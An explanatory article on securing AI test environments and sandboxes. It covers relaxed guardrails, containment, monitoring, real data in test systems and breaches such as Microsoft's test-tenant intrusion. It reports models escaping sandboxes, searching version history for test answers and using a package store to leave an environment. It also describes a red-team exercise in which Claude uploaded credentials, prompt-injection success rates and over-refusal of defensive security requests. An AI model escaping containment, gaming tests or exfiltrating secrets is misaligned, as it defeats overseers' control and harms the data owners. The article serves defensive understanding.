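# Security of AI test environments and sandboxes

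## What AI test environments are and why safety controls are relaxed in them

An AI test environment is a computer system on which an organisation develops, trains or evaluates an AI model, separate from the live service its customers use. Testers often switch off some of the model's safety controls there, partly to see what the model can do without them and partly because they believe that nothing outside the environment can be harmed. In 2026 that belief proved wrong several times, when models under test acted on real systems outside the tests. This happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; at its rival Anthropic; and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Relaxing controls during tests is older than AI agents, and is easiest to understand by looking at how people test ordinary software.

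### From development to production

Software normally passes through several environments before release. Developers write it in a development environment, combine their work in an integration environment and try out the result in staging, which copies the live site as closely as possible. The British government's guide *Working in pre-production environments* describes this sequence and places most of the testing in staging, including penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break in with permission. The software then moves to the production environment, the live systems that serve real users and hold real data. Every environment before production is a test environment, or "non-production". Many teams automate the moves between environments with a pipeline. According to a companion guide, *Deploying software regularly*, the pipeline keeps a version out of a later environment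 until the team has deployed and tested it in an earlier one.

Organisations separate test environments from production mainly to protect the live system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) require them to segregate development, testing, staging and production, so that faulty or malicious content is less likely to reach production. The guidelines also cover AI applications and software written by AI.

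Test environments get less protection of their own than production does. *Environments*, the UK Health Security Agency's rulebook, lists eight environments and requires only production to be "fully monitored, resilient, and secure". It protects the other seven largely by keeping valuable data out of them. They may hold only synthetic (invented) records, except for the final staging environment, which may also hold anonymised ones. The Office of the Public Guardian, which registers powers of attorney in England and Wales, is less strict and lets its most production-like test environment hold a copy of production data. The Australian rule would allow this only if the organisation secured the test environment at least as well as production.

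Some activities in AI development fit this chain rather poorly. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the model carries out the tasks as it learns, so a training run can involve running commands, writing files and fetching software. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes a research environment that gave each training or evaluation run its own confined computer, with tools that could include a command line, a browser and a package installer. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually before release, so that the developer can decide which safeguards it needs. In a red-team exercise, people attack their own organisation's system to find its weaknesses. A pilot puts an agent to work on a small scale, such as answering one department's support tickets, before anyone depends on it.

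AI models are awkward to test because they choose their own steps. A payroll program with a bug miscalculates wages, but it doesn't search for the answers to its test. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have, without being asked, escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company's engineers add that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down.

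### Agents, sandboxes and flags

An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, will read the files, run the program, change a line and run the program again, with no person typing the commands. In Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, the main program handles the model's request, but any shell command or Python code the model writes typically runs in a separate, isolated environment, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*.

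That separate place is a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code or agent running in it so that it cannot affect anything outside. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and normally could not touch the visitor's files. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) use the word more broadly, for an environment that also monitors the system, lets testers intervene and preserves evidence. They reasonably complain that researchers now use the same name for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, which leaves a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence from any of them. A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement for supervised trials, not a technical barrier. The EU's AI Act obliges member states to establish or join one, and Marcelin (2026) surveys these sandboxes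 in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Many security tests for agents take the form of a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built 898 tasks of this sort from real flaws in software such as the Linux operating system and the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The agent receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn them into a working attack. The flag sits where no legitimate request can reach it, so an agent that submits the right text has shown that it ran code it had no right to run. (It may still have cheated in another way, by using an easier flaw than the one in the task, and a second AI model checks for that.)

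ExploitGym uses the two common ways of confining code. Its tasks against ordinary programs run in a container, a confined group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. Its tasks against the Linux kernel run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which software called a hypervisor separates from the host. If these tasks ran in a container, an agent that broke the kernel would break the host's kernel too. Some consumer products also use virtual machines. Anthropic's desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, where the code can access the folder the user picked but not the rest of the disk.

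Egress is network traffic leaving an environment. An agent produces egress when it uploads a stolen file, but also when it downloads a harmless code library, because it must first send a request. Blocking all egress therefore prevents harmless downloads too. As a compromise, OpenAI's research environment placed an internal store of software packages between the agents and the public internet, but agents later used that store to get out of the environment.

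### Three kinds of control on one action

In February 2026, during an internal red-team exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. The researcher ran the instructions 25 times, and Claude sent the contents 24 times. Three kinds of safety controls could in principle have stopped this.

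Guardrails are controls on what a model will do. Safety training might have led Claude to decline the request. A classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as dangerous, might have caught it. A rule in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, might have forbidden it, or an approval step might have required the employee to confirm it. But these guardrails had little sign of an attack to detect, because the instruction came from the legitimate user, whom the phishing email had already deceived. Guardrails do well in less contrived conditions, but they only make a successful attack less likely. On one benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material an agent reads, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

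Containment means the technical limits that make a sandbox hold regardless of what the model is inclined to do: isolation from the host machine and limits on network access and credentials. A limit on egress would have blocked the upload, and a file boundary would have kept Claude from reaching the credentials. Anthropic concluded that nothing else could have held in this situation. AISI similarly grades the isolation of its own evaluations by which tools the model has, how well the host is protected from it, and what it can reach over the network. A gap in one limit tends to undermine the others. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a compromised agent with open network access can send out the sensitive files it finds, and one with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

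Monitoring means recording and checking what an agent or machine does so that it can be stopped if necessary. A monitor might have detected a coding agent opening a credentials file and then contacting an unfamiliar address, and either cut the connection or alerted a person who could cancel the credentials. An alert that arrives after the upload limits the damage but does not prevent it. Monitoring and containment can also interfere with each other. When corporate customers asked why their security software could not monitor Claude Cowork, the answer was that the virtual machine's isolation, which contained the agent, also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

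### The case for relaxing guardrails

Testing a new model with every guardrail in place can hide whether it could break into computers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 898 tasks with and without OpenAI's safety filters. It solved 120 with the filters off and none with the default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and in the rest the agent never got beyond looking around. A developer who saw only the filtered result would learn that the filters work, but almost nothing about what the model could do without them.

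The unfiltered result matters because the filter is not part of the model. Vetted security researchers can obtain access without it, an attacker may find a way past it, and the developer has to decide how strong to make it. OpenAI says it runs its cyber evaluations without the production classifiers for much the same reason, to estimate the most a model can do and design safeguards to match. Even unfiltered tests may underestimate what a model can do, because models can also learn to refuse during training. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 still declined to proceed 36 times and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so 23 times. How often a developer needs to run the unfiltered test is debatable, but using the filtered test as a substitute is hard to justify.

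Safety controls also hinder legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, a clearly defensive task. Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more common. A team building a security product with such a model would lose much of its working time to refusals, and would have an obvious reason to turn the filter off wherever that seemed safe.

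Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The company then built a sandbox in which the agent could write only inside its workspace and had no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This is probably the best argument for relaxing a guardrail, because it concerns security as well as convenience. A boundary that works without the user's attention may well protect them better than a prompt they have stopped reading. Anthropic's engineers wrote that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight," and they tightened the perimeter before they reduced the prompts.

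Guardrails exist to protect people. When a public chatbot refuses to write an attack, it may spare a real victim. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the target is a dummy, the flag is a meaningless string, and the tester discards the machine afterwards, so a refusal protects nobody and keeps the tester from measuring what the model can do. CNN's Hadas Gold writes in *What went wrong* that companies often remove the guardrails inside the sandbox to see everything the model can do, and rely on the sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the world.

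There is a good case for removing an agent's guardrails during testing, but the claim that nobody will get hurt depends entirely on the environment being sealed and holding nothing of value. If that assumption is wrong, the tester has put an agent with no guardrails within reach of real systems. Testers would still need an unfiltered measurement, but taking it would be dangerous. The case for removing guardrails also doesn't justify weaker containment or monitoring, which matter more once the guardrails are off.

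There are early reasons to doubt both that test environments are sealed and that they hold nothing of value. Anthropic warns its users that a sandbox that allows outbound network traffic can leak any data the agent can read. When AISI placed an agent in a sandbox with no outside network access except through internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out what it could about its surroundings, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. The two assumptions need separate tests. The first is an engineering question, and the incidents of 2026 bear on it directly. The second depends on what people have put in the environment, and organisations were copying customer records into test systems long before AI agents existed.

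## How real data ends up in test environments

In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. While dealing with the fault, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, and it left the copy there after fixing the fault. Nearly 18 months later an ethical hacker gained access to data on around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi told the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that it had failed to delete the data through an oversight. This account comes from the court's judgment, *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

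That is easy to believe. Somebody needs the copy on a particular day and makes it, but deleting it afterwards is often nobody's job.

### One customer, five copies

A broadband company that plans to change its billing software might copy its whole live database into staging to test whether the new version can handle real customer records, including unusual ones. The copy would include customers' names, dates of birth, addresses and card numbers, along with notes from their helpdesk calls. Developers, testers and their contractors could then read these records, though few of them could open the same records in the live system. Microsoft's *P = NP*, a post on cloud security, describes code moving from development towards production while data moves back into staging, development and research, and sometimes into an employee's personal "playground". Test copies tend to stay because the next release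 will need one too, and a fresh one can take weeks to prepare, according to Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025), a survey report from a company that sells data-masking software.

A full copy also includes everything else in the database, often including password hashes, login tokens and keys to outside services such as card payment processors. A copied key keeps working until someone replaces it. The flaw at Digi also affected a second database, which held newsletter subscribers' details and administrators' data that gave access to the website's interface.

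When a customer complains that the company has billed her twice, a developer can't reproduce the fault in staging because the copy of the data there predates it. The developer exports her account and a few thousand similar ones, then attaches the file to the bug report. Everyone with access to the bug tracker can now read it, perhaps including the supplier of the billing software. AEPD's *Personal Data Breaches*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority, quotes EU guidance under which such an extract needs authorisation, a record that auditors can check and a strict "need to know" rule. A developer with an angry customer waiting may skip all three. The file usually stays in the bug tracker after the fix, because bug trackers keep old reports by design.

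Next the company builds a support assistant. Its data scientists fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on their own examples, and the helpdesk's real conversations are the obvious choice. Singh and Bidasaria's *AI strategy blind spot* describes developers and data scientists who copy production data to fine-tune a model or evaluate its outputs because that is the quickest way. The environments that receive these copies can last for years. The data scientists and any outside service that runs the training can read Ana's call notes. Users of the finished model may occasionally see parts of them too, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A model memorises only some of its training data, so Perforce's claim that AI models "don't forget inputs" is too strong, but deleting the training file doesn't delete what the model has memorised.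 The team also has a reason to keep the file, because it will need it to retrain the model.

In Perforce's 2025 survey, 82% of managers believed that using sensitive data in AI training and testing was safe, yet 78% were highly concerned about theft or breach of training data. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% held both views.

The assistant also needs current facts about each account, which the team supplies through a retrieval index. Software cuts records and documents into short passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's prompt. Anyone who can question the assistant can retrieve Ana's notes unless the index carries over the original database's access rules. If the company deletes her from the live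 database, her passages stay in the index until someone rebuilds or updates it. Among companies that mask data, 81% do so for analytics and 62% for software testing, but Perforce found that at most 25% do so when they train models or develop retrieval systems.

The fifth copy comes from testing the assistant. Suppose it has become an agent that can look up accounts and issue refunds. The test software logs each prompt, tool call and tool result, so when the agent opens Ana's account, her record goes into the log. The testers and the company that hosts the logs can read it there, and perhaps the model's developer can too if the model runs on the developer's servers. Testers have a better reason to keep these logs than anyone has to keep the other copies, because the logs are the evidence for the test's result, and testers go back to them to rescore old runs or compare a new model with its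 predecessor.

If Ana then leaves the company and asks it to erase her data, the request covers all of these places. ComplyDog, a compliance software vendor, points out that the right of erasure applies to personal data wherever a company holds it, including in a staging snapshot. To comply, the company would first have to know that the copies exist.

### What the surveys can and cannot show

Most of the figures on this subject come from companies that sell products to address the problem. Perforce has published three surveys of managers at large organisations. The first, announced in August 2024 (Perforce, 2024), had 250 senior respondents, according to *Report reveals data security risks in non-production environments* (Salmon, 2024). The 2025 edition had 280, and *The Third Annual State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (Perforce, 2026) had 518. K2view, which sells masking and synthetic-data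 software, published its own survey as *Only 4% of development and test environments are fully compliant* (K2view, 2026), but the announcement gives no sample size.

| Survey | Respondents | Breach or theft outside production | Allow compliance exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perforce, 2024 | 250 | 54% | 86% |
| Perforce, 2025 | 280 | 60% | 84% |
| Perforce, 2026 | 518 | 34% | 84% |
| K2view, 2026 | not given | 7%, over three years | not given |

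The breach figures are nearly useless as a rate. Perforce's 2025 and 2026 surveys asked whether the organisation had experienced a breach or theft of sensitive data in non-production environments, without setting a period. The letter that opens the 2025 edition adds "in the past year", which the question does not support. The share of a fixed group of companies that has ever had a breach cannot fall, yet the reported share fell from 60% to 34% in a year, so most of the fall must come from a change in who answered. Rosen, Millenacker and Taskaya (2026) explain in *The Third Annual State of Data Compliance and Security Report* that they enlarged the survey to represent more kinds of job. According to Perforce's breakdowns, software engineers went from 3% of respondents to 18%, while information-security staff, who are probably more likely to hear about a breach, went from 21% to 10%.

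The 84% figure for exceptions also overstates how many companies grant real waivers. Respondents could tick several kinds of exception, and the most popular in 2026, at 48%, was "We use data minimization". This means using no more personal data than the purpose needs, which European law requires of everybody, so it is odd to count it as a lapse. While 38% allowed a limited data set, only 29% ticked the answer that describes a real waiver, an exception "if business accepts the risk", though that is still a lot of companies.

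K2view reports that 76% of organisations had a sensitive-data incident outside production within three years. Nearly all of them reported "internal compliance issues" (71% of organisations). Ransomware and other security incidents affected 12%, and breaches or data loss affected 7%, so the 76% figure is about ten times the breach rate.

In Perforce's 2025 survey, every respondent's organisation held data outside production that was subject to privacy regulation, and in 2026 about 99.5% did. By then 99% had a masking policy for these environments, yet 20% said they protected the data in only some of them. In K2view's survey, 88% of respondents rated their core production systems "fully compliant", compared with 4% for development and test environments and 2% for AI environments. Respondents rated themselves, and "fully compliant" is a demanding phrase, so the 4% may reflect caution as much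 as real risk. But the sponsor's interest doesn't easily explain such a wide gap between answers to similar questions.

K2view's respondents also kept an average of 29 full copies of production databases outside production, and K2view's *The 2026 State of Enterprise Data Compliance* (2026) puts the average at 55 for companies with 10,000 or more employees. Perforce's 2025 figures are for copies of each dataset, with 54% of respondents keeping one or two and 42% keeping three to six. These figures could be consistent with K2view's, since a company with ten databases and three copies of each would have 30 copies.

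Auditors and regulators provide independent evidence, though there is less of it. In 2010 the Auditor-General of the Australian state of Victoria found that a government body had used real personal data from its payroll and personnel systems to develop and test an application, according to a newspaper account relayed in Dissent's *AU* (2010). In 2019 the Norwegian Confederation of Sport was testing ways to move a database into the cloud when an error exposed the personal data of 3.2 million people, including more than 486,000 children, on the open internet for 87 days. The Norwegian data protection authority fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner (€125,000) and found that the test could have used synthetic data, or at least far fewer real records, according to the announcement reprinted in the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021). The authority knew of no one who had exploited the error. These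 cases show that large, ordinary organisations have tested with real records when they didn't need to, but they can't establish a rate either, since regulators see only what somebody discovers and reports.

### Changing the data before copying it

A company can reduce the harm by altering the data before it leaves production. A small invented table from Ana's broadband company illustrates the main methods.

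| Customer no. | Name | Date of birth | Postcode | Card number | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Ana Ruiz | 14 March 1958 | 9012 | ends 4417 | Basic |
| 1042 | Tom Berg | 2 November 1991 | 9012 | ends 0935 | Fibre |
| 1043 | Ines Okoro | 30 July 1974 | 7740 | ends 6128 | Fibre |
| 1044 | Paul Lind | 9 May 1983 | 7740 | ends 2250 | Basic |

Data masking replaces sensitive values with altered ones that keep their format. Static masking permanently overwrites the values in a copy of the data before anyone loads it into staging. For example, the masking software might replace the name "Ana Ruiz" with "Clara Novak" and customer number 1041 with 7730. It must make the same replacement everywhere. If the payments table still refers to customer 1041, the billing software will find payments with no matching customer, and the test will fail for a reason unrelated to the billing software.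 Database engineers call this consistency referential integrity, and preserving it across several linked systems is a large part of the work.

Dynamic masking hides values from certain users when they view data, but leaves the stored data unchanged. It suits a live medical system where doctors may see a diagnosis but the finance team may not. It is a poor choice for a test environment, because a person or agent that reaches the stored data directly will find the real names. Perforce warns against using it as the only defence in development and testing. In its 2025 survey, 76% of respondents used it somewhere outside production, usually alongside other methods.

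Tokenisation replaces a value with a meaningless stand-in and keeps the link between the two in a separate, guarded store. Ana's card number becomes "K7Q2", and the original can be recovered only through the store. A leak of the staging copy then doesn't expose card numbers, provided that nothing in staging has permission to query the store.

Subsetting copies only some of the rows, together with the rows in other tables that belong to them. If the new billing software affects only postcode 9012, the engineers can leave the other customers out. After masking, tokenisation and subsetting, the table looks like this:

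| Customer no. | Name | Date of birth | Postcode | Card number | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7730 | Clara Novak | 14 March 1958 | 9012 | K7Q2 | Basic |
| 2218 | Henry Malik | 2 November 1991 | 9012 | M4XD | Fibre |

The first row still describes Ana, even though nobody can work out "Ana Ruiz" from "Clara Novak" and the masking is therefore irreversible in the vendors' sense. A former neighbour who knows her date of birth can find her, and so can a thief with a list of names, birth dates and postcodes stolen from another company. If 5,000 people live in postcode 9012 and their births are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,000 dates, roughly 84% of them share a date of birth with nobody else in the postcode. (Real births are less even, which lowers the figure a little.) Anyone who matches the row then knows that everything attached to customer 7730 is about Ana, including the payments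 and calls. The call notes may even contain her name, because software that masks the name column won't necessarily change "Mrs Ruiz rang again about her bill".

For this reason ComplyDog advises that masked production data almost always remains personal data in law, and that masking reduces the risk but the rules still apply. Masking makes data useless to criminals, as Perforce claims, only if the company also alters the fields that look harmless. The company could shorten dates of birth to the year, which would put Ana in a group of about 60 people, but the engineers could then no longer check properly whether a pensioner's discount starts on the right day.

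Synthetic data avoids the matching problem because the customers are invented. A script can produce rows that follow set rules, or a model can learn the real table's patterns and generate similar rows. The second method needs some care because the model may reproduce an unusual customer's record almost exactly. The Norwegian authority recommends fictitious records, which it calls "Donald Duck data", and they are adequate for many tests.

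Synthetic data is least realistic for unusual records. Over the years, a real customer table accumulates people with two accounts, one-letter surnames and contracts signed on 29 February. Nobody writing a script to generate data will think of all these cases, and a model that learns the common patterns may leave them out, although new software tends to fail on just these records. Similarly, an AI support assistant may do well on tidy invented complaints but struggle with a customer who misspells the product's name and raises several problems in one message. Microsoft accepts that leaving out real data always loses some of its properties, and predicts that companies will keep copying it for that reason. In K2view's survey, 79% of respondents named realism and accuracy as the main barrier to synthetic data. Only 7% of Perforce's 2025 respondents usually used synthetic data to train AI models,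 while 25% had tried it and run into problems with speed, scale or realism.

### The rules on live data in tests

Data-protection law and the main security standards allow real data in a test under some conditions. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, requires security appropriate to the risk that the processing poses to people. The AEPD, Spain's data-protection authority, interprets this requirement as applying in full to testing. It says the risk in a pre-production environment may be as high as in production, or higher, because development work often involves extra contractors, different cloud providers and less reliable code. An organisation that fails to protect real data appropriately in a test environment breaches Article 32.

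The AEPD also quotes guidelines from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions. Under these guidelines, institutions should avoid real data in testing and use artificial or altered data where possible. If careful analysis shows that a test with such data would not be valid, the institution may use a limited amount of real data, but it must document the decision and add safeguards. For special categories of data, such as health records, it also needs the explicit consent of the people concerned.

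One of the Supervisor's reasons is that an institution may not use data for purposes for which it did not collect them. The CJEU took a more permissive view in the Digi case. It held that a company may copy customer data into a test database if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and it saw a specific link between correcting errors in a subscriber database and providing the service that subscribers had paid for. But the law forbids storing personal data for longer than the purpose requires, and the court treated as irrelevant Digi's claim that it had failed to delete the copy after the tests through an oversight. The Budapest court then found that Digi had made the copy lawfully but kept it unlawfully. According to Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Hungarian authority cut the fine from 100 million forints to 80 million (about €208,000).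 The authority also held against Digi that the flaw had been known and repairable for nine years.

By that reasoning, the developer who extracted Ana's account to correct her bill has a fairly strong case until the fault is fixed. The fine-tuning set is harder to defend because training an assistant on her calls is less closely connected to supplying her broadband, and the judgment doesn't settle whether the connection is close enough.

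In the United States, an enhancement to the system development control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires organisations to approve, document and control any use of live data in preproduction. They must also protect the environment "at the same impact or classification level as any live data in use" there. The Australian guidelines described earlier are much the same. A company that follows either rule loses most of the savings and convenience of a test environment, so it has a good reason to use invented data instead.

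ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is far less specific. The full text of its control 8.33, as quoted in AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.33*, is "Test information shall be appropriately selected, protected and managed." Control 8.31 requires organisations to separate and secure their development, test and production environments. A companion standard, ISO 27002, gives the detail. Its 2022 edition added that organisations should protect sensitive information in tests by means such as masking or removal, according to ISMS.online's *ISO 27002 Control 8.33*. Two companies could therefore both hold an ISO 27001 certificate and treat Ana's record quite differently.

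Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, banned live card numbers from testing and development outright. Version 4.0 lets a company use them in pre-production if it includes that environment in its cardholder data environment (the systems that handle card data) and meets every applicable requirement of the standard there. Cloudaware's *6.5.5 Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments* gives both wordings. Version 4.0.1 keeps the newer text, which WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5* reproduces. The standard also requires access controls that enforce the separation between pre-production and production, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*.

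Testers can easily break this rule by accident when they use expired cards. Banks often reissue a card with the same number and a new expiry date, so the numbers on last year's expired cards may still be live. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5* notes that the company itself must confirm that a number can no longer be used for payment and no longer poses a fraud risk before treating it as harmless.

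## Why test environments are easier to break into

Test environments that hold real data are worth attacking, and their lighter protection makes an attack more likely to succeed. An intruder who wants a company's records can get in through any system connected to them, and the least protected one is the obvious choice. There are no good figures on whether attackers break into test environments more often than into production, and some test environments are harder to reach because only staff can connect to them. The argument that test environments are weaker is based on a few well-known faults and on intrusions in which attackers exploited those faults.

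### Seven common weaknesses

People working in test environments tend to have broad access, and they often share it. Developers there constantly install software, change settings and reset databases, so making everyone an administrator is easier than working out who needs what. Rob Forbes, a security architect who worked on a major retailer's test platform, later had to ask why developers there had administrator accounts for the database, according to IT Brew's *When a test platform fails*. An attacker needs only one such password. If many people or programs share a login, the logs can't show which of them used it, and replacing the password interrupts everybody's work. In the cloud, a machine can also have a role, a set of permissions available to programs running on it. Somebody who breaks into a harmless demonstration program may therefore get the machine's permissions too. According to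 Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 18% of organisations have badly over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services can assume. Tenable sells tools for finding such roles, and its figure doesn't separate test systems from live ones.

Long-lived credentials give attackers more time to use stolen access. A key that a tester pasted into a script two years ago may still work, because changing it would break the script and no customer would notice the benefit. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, the attacker relied heavily on exposed service credentials (those used by programs rather than people) once able to run code. The recommended remedy is credentials that expire quickly. A key that lasts an hour is nearly useless to someone who finds it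 in an old file, but a short lifetime does less to stop an intruder who still controls the machine and can request another.

Late patching leaves known flaws open. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals the flaw to attackers, so unpatched machines become easier to attack as soon as the fix is out. Organisations can easily leave test machines until last, because an attack on them seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Testers may also deliberately keep the same software version so that results stay comparable from month to month. One of the machines that OpenAI used for evaluations in July 2026 had a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. The difference between test and production environments is probably one of degree, since Tenable found that 86% of organisations host third-party code packages with critical vulnerabilities.

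Sparse logging makes it easier for an intruder to stay in a system unnoticed. Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026), a report from a company that sells security testing, describes development and training systems that have no monitoring or alerts and that security teams leave out of their regular scans. Even good alarms are less effective in test environments, because testers crash programs, log in at odd hours and run strange commands, so an intruder's activity can look like a test. Intruders are even harder to spot during an AI cyber evaluation, because the agent's assigned work is to attack something.

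Teams also forget test systems. Customers complain when a live service fails, but a machine started for a demonstration six months ago has no customers to report problems. It misses updates, nobody reads its logs, and its passwords still follow the rules from when it was set up. Pentera recommends automatic expiry for temporary systems: "If it doesn't have an end date, it will run forever."

Missing authentication means that the system doesn't properly check who is connecting. A developer may leave out the login to save time, trusting that nobody knows the address. But attackers can find the system with search engines that index machines connected to the internet rather than web pages. A default password is little better than none. Of 616 copies of one training application that Pentera found online, 334 still accepted the default password.

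The last weakness, a trust link into production, often does the most damage. Such a link exists when live systems accept something from the test environment, such as network connections, shared logins or an application's permissions. The retailer's test platform was connected to production databases, so test changes altered live data. In 2021 an attacker got into the lab environment of the US telephone company T-Mobile by imitating a legitimate connection to a piece of equipment. The attacker guessed the passwords of several servers, moved through the network and stole personal data on tens of millions of people, according to CyberScoop's report on the later settlement.

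### From an old test tenant to executives' email

The best-documented example is an intrusion at Microsoft in 2023–24. Microsoft disclosed it in January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024) and published a longer technical account six days later (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers were a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

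In late November 2023 the group began a password spray against an old test tenant, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A tenant is an organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and settings. The group kept the number of attempts low and sent them through ordinary home internet connections, so they didn't trigger account locks and were hard to tell from normal traffic. One password was enough to get into an account because the account had no multifactor authentication, a second check such as a code on a phone.

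A weak password had given the attackers an account in a test tenant that nobody used for live work. From there they found and took over an old test application that used OAuth, a standard that lets an application access data under permissions somebody has granted it. The application still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, so the attackers could use it to get in there too.

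The attackers then created more applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They used the old test application's permissions to give the new applications a role that could open mailboxes. According to Microsoft, intruders use applications this way to keep their access even if they lose the account they started with. Midnight Blizzard read mail from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, but these included accounts belonging to senior leaders and staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. It was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

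Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Investigators traced it through the activity logs of the mail system, which the attackers had reached from the test tenant. In January Microsoft had no evidence that they had reached its source code. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reprints the company's March statement that the attackers were using secrets found in the stolen emails and had gained access to some source code repositories and internal systems.

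A second login check would probably have kept the attackers out of the test tenant, and deleting the tenant certainly would have. But the most valuable missing control was a limit on the test application's permissions, which would have confined the attackers to a tenant with little in it even after they had the password. In its accounts of the attack, Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application had such access.

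Microsoft says that a team setting up the same tenant today would have to use multifactor authentication. The old tenant became dangerous because it was not updated as the company's rules improved. After the attack, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems even where this disrupted its business.

Microsoft said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who worked for Microsoft's competitor SentinelOne, disagreed. According to The Stack, he argued that the technique works only on Microsoft's cloud identity and email services and that other companies had been breached through the same flaws. The two explanations are compatible, because Midnight Blizzard needed both a neglected tenant and a permission system in which one forgotten application could have so much access.

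### Training applications on the open internet

Pentera's research gives some idea of how often these weaknesses occur together. Companies teach staff about security with deliberately insecure applications, such as Juice Shop and Damn Vulnerable Web Application, which belong on a closed network. Pentera's Noam Yaffe searched the internet for ten such applications and found 1,926 working copies on 1,626 servers. He ran automated attacks on the 974 servers hosted in Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and collected 109 distinct sets of cloud credentials, about one for every nine servers. Some gave administrator control of the whole cloud account.

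About 20% of the 616 copies of Damn Vulnerable Web Application already contained intruders' tools, including software that mined cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The press announcement from Pentera (2026) applies this figure to all the exposed environments, which the full report doesn't support.

The research published in January 2026 had already appeared in August 2025 as E.V.A. Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025). Pentera describes the 974 cloud servers as "enterprise-owned", but students and hobbyists rent machines from the same clouds, and many of the search results had no obvious owner. The research also doesn't compare test environments with production systems. Still, three of the owners Pentera identified were Cloudflare, F5 and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. They confirmed the exposures and fixed them. If such companies can leave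 an insecure application online with working cloud credentials, ordinary companies surely can too.

### What an AI test environment offers an attacker

Besides copied customer data, an AI test environment may hold several things that an ordinary test environment doesn't, some of which can't be recovered once stolen.

| Asset | What an attacker gains | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
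| Unreleased model | Abilities that the public doesn't have yet | Cut off access |
| Model endpoint without guardrails | Answers that the public version refuses to give | Cut off access |
| Model weights | A permanent copy to run anywhere | Almost nothing |
| Evaluation answers | High scores without the ability they should measure | Write new tasks |
| Prompt logs | Personal data, business secrets and sometimes passwords | Replace the passwords |
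| Computing power | Free use of expensive machines | Remove the intruder and rebuild |
| Cloud keys | Whatever the keys open | Replace them and check what they opened |

An endpoint is an address where programs send requests, in this case prompts for the model. OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely in the ExploitGym tests, so an outsider who found an unfiltered endpoint would have a far better hacking tool than a paying customer. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The owner can close an endpoint, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model involved into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

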